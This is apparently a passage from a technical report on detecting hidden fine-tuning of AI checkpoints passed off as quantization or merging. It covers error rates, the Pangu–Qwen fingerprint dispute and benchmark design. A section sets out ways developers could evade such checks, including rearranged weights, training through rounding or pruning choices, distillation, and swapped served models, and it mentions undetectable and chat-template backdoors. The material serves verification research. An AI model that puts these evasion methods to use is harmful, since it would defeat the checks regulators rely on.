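Slightly more than half of the flagged developers are honest. If the test were only as good as the limits from the parentage benchmark, with a 79% hit rate and a 2.8% false positive rate, it would flag about 8 false declarations and 28 honest ones, so about four in five accusations would be wrong.

For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the test would have to raise no false alarms on about 2,800 independent checkpoints that have no hidden fine-tuning.

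The probability that a flagged developer did hidden training also depends on other evidence about that developer. With these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds of hidden training by 95, the ratio of 95% to 1%. For a developer picked at random, a flag raises the probability from 1% (odds of 10 to 990) to 49%. If inspectors already had reason to put the probability at 20%, the same flag would raise it to 96%. They would have to set the 20% before seeing the test result, or the result could influence it.

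A second statistical test may not help much, because an unusual quantizer that triggers one test could also trigger the other. Asking the developer for the missing settings is more useful, because only a developer who didn't hide training can provide settings that reproduce the weights exactly. If nine in ten of the wrongly flagged developers could provide them, about one false alarm would remain alongside the 9.5 correct ones. This is a good reason to treat an unexplained change as the start of an inquiry.

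### What people argued about in the Pangu dispute

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how hard it is to interpret a similarity score without knowing what unrelated models score. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gave four curves per model. They rescaled each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves for each matrix type. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927.

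Simple curves can correlate strongly by chance, so a correlation of 0.927 may not be decisive. The sequences (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) have a correlation of 0.98 just because both rise. If two companies' training methods both produce larger weights in later layers, their models could correlate strongly without sharing any weights.

A correlation of 0.927 is only slightly above the range within Alibaba's Qwen family, 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models with similar training. It looks more unusual against the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7, which comes from twelve models they compared. But twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to show that unrelated models score this high less than 1% of the time.

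Huawei replied on July 5, 2025, a day after the paper appeared. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei said it had followed open-source licences and kept the required notices, according to zhangxinyue's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The notice adds little to the case, because reused code doesn't show that anyone reused weights. Some commenters argued that standard deviations aren't enough to establish that two models are similar. The Decoder found that an archived copy of the deleted analysis was still available.

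Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found it 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. Chen and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably separate independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, and that the two groups' scores overlapped around 0.92. The method's measured accuracy may depend on which unrelated models researchers include. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin", which seems consistent with the public evidence.

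Zhang and Goldstein use a different approach that doesn't need a collection of unrelated models. They assume that the best rotation between two unrelated embedding tables would be random, and calculate how likely it is to resemble a simple reordering. For tables with n columns and a score c, which can be at most n, the bound is approximately

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! accounts for the possible reorderings. With 896 columns, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary and new embeddings, then trained it further. The score was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, which was not significant. After 3.3 billion tokens it was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

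Such a p-value is only as reliable as the assumption that unrelated models differ by a random rotation. Zhang and Goldstein checked this with models trained on the same data from different random starting points, and found no significant match. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues had checked their own test the same way. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a similar check for another test. The twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared couldn't be used for such a check.

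Bin Adil and Aamir concluded from the dispute that a tool should print the scores of unrelated models beside every result. An inspector looking for hidden training similarly needs the scores of honestly compressed models. For example, a finding that 6% of codes changed is hard to interpret without knowing that honest copies of similar models differ by at most 0.2%.

### A benchmark that would measure reliability

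A useful benchmark would contain pairs of checkpoints that went through the same declared operation, with hidden training in only one of each pair. The people running the tests shouldn't know which one. The table is a guide to what to vary.

| Factor | Cases to include |
|---|---|
| Declared operation | Rounding to nearest, GGUF with and without an importance matrix, GPTQ, AWQ, linear merges, slerp, TIES and DARE |
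| Bits per weight | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, plus 16 for merges |
| Hidden training | None, LoRA at several ranks, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Size of the trained change | From 0.05% to 5% of the weights' overall length |
| Difficult honest cases | Unknown builds, different GPU types, missing settings, direct edits and extracted LoRAs |
| Parent models | Several families and sizes, including parents that are already quantized |

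Some of the trained checkpoints should have final weights that lie exactly on a quantized parent's grid, like those in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*.

The benchmark should hold out whole families of models. For instance, researchers could set their thresholds on Llama and Mistral models, then measure errors on Qwen and OLMo models. If versions of the same parent model appeared in both groups, the thresholds might fit that parent's peculiarities, making the measured error rates too low.

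Many files from a few parents also count for less than their number suggests. If each parent contributes m files and the errors within a parent have a correlation of ρ, then N files carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 honest files from 30 parents and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 55. Zero errors would then support a false-positive rate below only about 5%, even though 300 independent files would support 1%. Adding parents therefore helps more than quantizing the same parent in more ways.

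The true history of each checkpoint needs independent confirmation. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) shows one way to do this in its parentage benchmark, which has 22 models, 19 candidate parents and 411 pairs, and includes siblings and ancestors as difficult wrong answers. A separate audit checked every parent against public records and graded the evidence, giving 15 the top grade, six the middle grade and one the lowest. Public records wouldn't be enough for a test for hidden training, because an uploader may not mention all the training. The organizers would have to make the checkpoints themselves and keep the logs.

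Researchers should report results separately for each operation and amount of training, since an average could hide the fact that a test works at 8 bits but fails at 3. They should also report how often the verdict was "not decidable". Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a tool made few false accusations only because it returned that verdict in nearly every case.

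## How training could pass for compression or merging

The tests so far mostly assume a developer who trains a model in the usual way and then denies it. A developer who knows the tests could train the model in a way they miss. The table lists six such ways.

| Disguise | Check it defeats | Check that answers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before an honest compression | Re-running from the source the developer names | A chain of registered checkpoints | Models from before the first registration |
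| A trained model among the parents of a merge | The merge threshold, and the residual if the developer lists the model under a false description | Registration of every parent | Public parents with unknown histories |
| Changes within the tolerance | Counts of changed weights | Exact re-running | Old files that nobody can reproduce |
| Rearranged weights | Subtraction and cosines | Comparisons that rearrangement doesn't affect | Rotations that the inspector can't undo |
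| Learning through permitted choices | Grid tests, and sometimes cell tests | Limits on those choices | A little selection between allowed versions |
| Distillation into fresh weights | Every comparison of weights | Computing records and behavioural tests | Small runs on unmonitored chips |

### A chain of registered checkpoints

The simplest disguise is to train the model and then actually compress it. Re-running the compression can't detect this, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, so the inspector has to trace the source model back to a file from before the restriction.

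A register makes this possible. Whenever a developer creates a checkpoint, an outside body records its hash, its inputs and the operation that produced it. For the June checkpoint, the register might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Registered | Declared origin | Inspector's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Before the restriction | Trained by the developer | Compare the hash |
| Older fine-tune | Before the restriction | Trained by the developer | Compare the hash |
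| May | After the restriction | Merge of March and the older fine-tune | Re-run the merge |
| June | After the restriction | 4-bit copy of May | Re-run the quantization |

If both re-runs match, June contains no training from after the restriction. A secretly trained model has either no entry in this chain or a late entry that no permitted operation reproduces.

Liu and Tsai propose something similar for quantized files. The developer signs a list of everything that went into the file, and independent parties repeat the quantization and publish their results in a log whose entries can't be deleted. The list covers parts that aren't weights, such as the template that formats a conversation. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a backdoor in this template without changing any weights.

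Under rules that allow small training runs, the chain also needs a way to check those runs. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to checkpoints saved during the run, and the verifier then picks random segments to repeat. The random choice depends on information that doesn't exist until after the commitment, so the developer can't prepare only the segments that the verifier will check. *OVIG* (2026) also replays training between saved checkpoints, and includes the optimizer's internal state where the training method needs it to resume. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a check that the final checkpoint belongs to the recorded run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that such methods still need research and development. These methods can show that a declared run is genuine, but not that the developer did no other training.

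Merges need the same treatment for every parent. If a developer leaves a trained parent off the list, its contribution shows up in the residual, but an automatic scan may not flag it. The modelDNA scan by Bin Adil and Aamir reports a likely merge only when the parents come from different families, and a secret fine-tune of March belongs to the same family as March. The inspector can fit the proportions again on the normalization weights. A disagreement between the two fits suggests that something is missing but doesn't prove it. The fits also disagreed for NeuralPipe, because its published recipe merges those weights in different proportions.

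If the developer lists the trained model but calls it an old fine-tune, the fit and the re-run both succeed, and the only sign of the deception is that the model was never registered. Public models are harder to judge, because a stranger may have uploaded a useful parent last week, and the inspector can't tell whether that stranger works with the developer. A strict rule would allow only registered parents, but it would also rule out many innocent merges.

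### Small changes and rearranged weights

In Liu and Tsai's measurements, training that altered up to about 0.2% of 4-bit weights could pass for a difference between honest builds. They also found that someone who chose which weights to change could hide more than twice as many changes, although these would be the smallest changes available.

Tolerances can add up over several releases. If a developer updates a quantized model ten times, each time starting from the previous file and staying within a 0.2% tolerance, the last file could differ from an honest one by about 2%. An inspector can prevent this by re-running from the registered checkpoint every time.

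Rearranging or rescaling the hidden units can make simple comparisons completely wrong. When Thakur and Khoury strongly rescaled small networks, a distance measure that had ranked every related pair above every unrelated one reversed that order (the AUROC fell from 1 to 0). Their own score still ranked every pair correctly.

A developer who says that June came from March gains little by rearranging the weights, because the rearrangement would itself need explaining. Rearrangement is more useful for presenting a trained descendant of March as an unrelated older model. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest treating it as a warning sign when two models have low direct similarity but high similarity on a measure that rearrangement doesn't affect. Quantizers that rotate the weights can produce the same combination, so the inspector should rule those out first.

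### Learning through permitted choices

Quantizing, pruning and merging all involve choices that a developer can use to train the model. Wu, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, fine-tuned models by searching among the allowed 4-bit codes. Every intermediate version is a valid 4-bit file, so an inspector can't tell from the presence of a grid whether the model was trained. The method also avoids rounding a trained model afterward, which in their example lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score on school mathematics problems by 13.4 percentage points.

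Honest quantizers can also search through rounding choices. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) presents one that can tune these choices across the whole model using a small set of sample text. Honest quantization differs from fine-tuning mainly in its goal, which is to reproduce the parent's outputs rather than improve the answers to some task. An inspector could therefore quantize March honestly and compare its answers with June's. If June's answers differ from March's much more on one subject than on others, June's developer may have chosen the rounding to teach that subject.

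Training can look like pruning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, trained models only by learning which weights to set to zero. For Llama 3 8B, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The method worked less well on smaller models. Every weight in the resulting model is either zero or identical to the parent's, as is usual after simple pruning. But removing so few weights saves almost no memory, so a developer would struggle to explain it as compression. The inspector can also repeat the declared pruning rule and see whether it removes the same weights.

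The choice of sample text affects which abilities survive compression. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) quantized Llama 3 8B with GPTQ and got the best mathematics results, 31.2%, with English text. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that the subject of the text mattered for GPTQ but not for the other quantizers it tested. *GSQ* (2026) reports that the choice of text has a noticeable effect at 2 bits. In these experiments, the text preserved abilities the model already had, so choosing the text probably offers less room for new learning than controlling the rounding directly.

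A search over merge proportions can produce an ability that neither parent had. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that combined a Japanese model with a mathematics model, and the result did very well at mathematical reasoning in Japanese. Such a search leaves no residual. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes a method that starts with a merge and then tries random changes that no mixture of the parents could produce. These changes should leave a residual.

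We can estimate how much freedom a rule leaves by counting bits. Choosing one of N options conveys at most log₂ N bits.

| Permitted choice | Freedom it leaves | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding each of 7 billion weights up or down | 7 billion bits, or 875 MB | Round to nearest, with a fixed rule for ties |
| A separate proportion for each of 224 matrices, in steps of 0.01 | About 1,500 bits, or 186 bytes | One proportion for the whole model, in steps of 0.1 (3.5 bits) |
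| Keeping the best of 1,000 versions | 10 bits | Fix the settings before anyone tests the result |
| Choosing the sample text | Depends on the quantizer | Use a fixed public text |

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a 7-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. This suggests that a rule can't treat a few hundred free numbers as harmless. It doesn't mean that 186 bytes of merge proportions could teach the same thing, because proportions can only mix what the parents already contain.

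### Why the size of the difference says little

The experiment shows that a very simple change can have a large effect, but not that only 13 weights moved, because the 13 numbers controlled a change spread over many matrices. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues also report a rise from 76% to 91% on school problems, but their table lists a starting score of 88.2% for the same model, so that gain may be much smaller. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning a lot without moving the weights far.

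The direction of a change matters as much as its size. When Liu and Tsai raised all the main scales in a 4-bit model by 2%, almost 99% of the weights moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which is similar to ordinary 4-bit rounding error. Yet perplexity rose from about 11 to over a million, probably because the shifts added up, whereas rounding errors point in random directions and partly cancel. In another test, tiny edits to a single token's row in the embedding table made a model say that the opposite of hot is "hot", but a similar edit failed on an arithmetic question.

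The size of the difference is also a poor measure of the computing spent. Suppose each training step moves the weights by a distance s. If all the steps point the same way, T steps move them by

T · s.

If the steps point in unrelated directions, they move the weights by only about

√T · s.

Taking 100 steps in the same direction moves the weights as far as taking 10,000 steps in unrelated directions, but the second run takes a hundred times as much computing. Doubling the learning rate also roughly doubles the size of each step without any extra computing.

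In reinforcement learning, some of the computing may not change the weights at all. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had the model write four answers to each problem and compared each answer's score with the average for the four. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update even though the model had to write the answers.

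Merging can involve even more computing for a simple result. *Model Merging* estimates that testing the candidates in one 1,000-trial search for good proportions would take over a month on a single consumer GPU, and describes a method that needs about a day. Both searches produce a short list of proportions that anyone can apply in a single merge, so enforcing a limit on computing requires records of the computing used.

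### Distillation and records of computing

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, nothing in its weights links it to the teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points, but the student's ancestry score stayed near zero. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method based on weights can detect this kind of copying.

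A developer couldn't use distillation to pass June off as a compressed copy of March, because June would fail the parentage test. But they could secretly train March, distil the result into fresh weights and say that the new model is an old one from another project. That claim would fail if the register had no entry for the model from before the restriction. Behavioural tests could add evidence by showing that the new model shares unusual mistakes with March, although models trained on similar data can also behave alike.

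Distillation also takes computing, so an inspector could look for it in records of chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its declared and verified work leaves too little capacity for a forbidden run. This is difficult because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an inspector would have to decide whether the repeats explain the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that each piece of work have a certificate stating how much computing it used, so that a developer can account for all its chips only by disclosing every certificate.

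These totals may help detect large training runs, but a small fine-tune is much harder to find. Fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, could do this in about one second. If its recorded total were off by 1%, the unexplained computing from one day would be enough for over 800 such runs.

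For this reason, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors need evidence about each piece of work, not just totals. Even a split between training and ordinary use can mislead, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this blurs the line between running a model and training it. A developer could label the writing stage as ordinary use.

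Such monitoring isn't ready yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the connection between a data centre and the outside world, but leaves open how to check whether declared work obeys the rules. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that enforcement currently depends on self-reporting, which they argue cryptographic proofs could eventually replace.

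### The checkpoint in use

Even a perfect inspection covers only the file the developer hands over, and the developer may run a different one. This already happens in commercial services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't match the published weights. Saving money is one possible motive, since smaller and more heavily quantized models cost less to run.

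An inspector who has the declared weights can compare their outputs with the service's. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that needs no help from the provider. With about ten samples per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. *DiFR* (2025) makes the comparison more sensitive by fixing the random numbers used to choose each word, so that unaltered copies produce almost the same text. It could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, though a light fine-tune might be harder to detect.

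These tests can't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips produce receipts linking a running model to one that inspectors have verified. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes recording data-centre traffic and checking random samples to see whether only listed models were running.

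Cryptographers have also proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks built on random features so that no efficient inspection of the weights can find it. The proof assumes that some well-studied lattice problems are hard.

### Do the costs of evasion add up?

Bin Adil and Aamir argue that several independent tests make evasion difficult, because a developer has to defeat all of them at once. One of Thakur and Khoury's experiments on a small network provides some evidence for this. Lowering the ancestry score to the detection threshold reduced the model's performance by 1.5%, and pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

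Liu and Tsai rely on exact re-running instead, because their statistics failed to detect targeted edits. *SciCheck* similarly repeats part of the computation when checking training records, because statistics can't prove that a run took place.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the tests fail independently. If three tests each miss 30% of cases and their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of cases get past all three. But if the same disguise works against all three, adding tests doesn't help.

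The argument that evasion gets harder is strongest when a developer wants to hide where a model came from, because they have to remove several kinds of similarity without ruining the model. A developer who openly says that the June model came from the March model can leave those similarities in place. They can train first, compress the result honestly and pass every test of the compression with no extra effort, unless the inspector can trace the source to a registered checkpoint or find the training in computing records.
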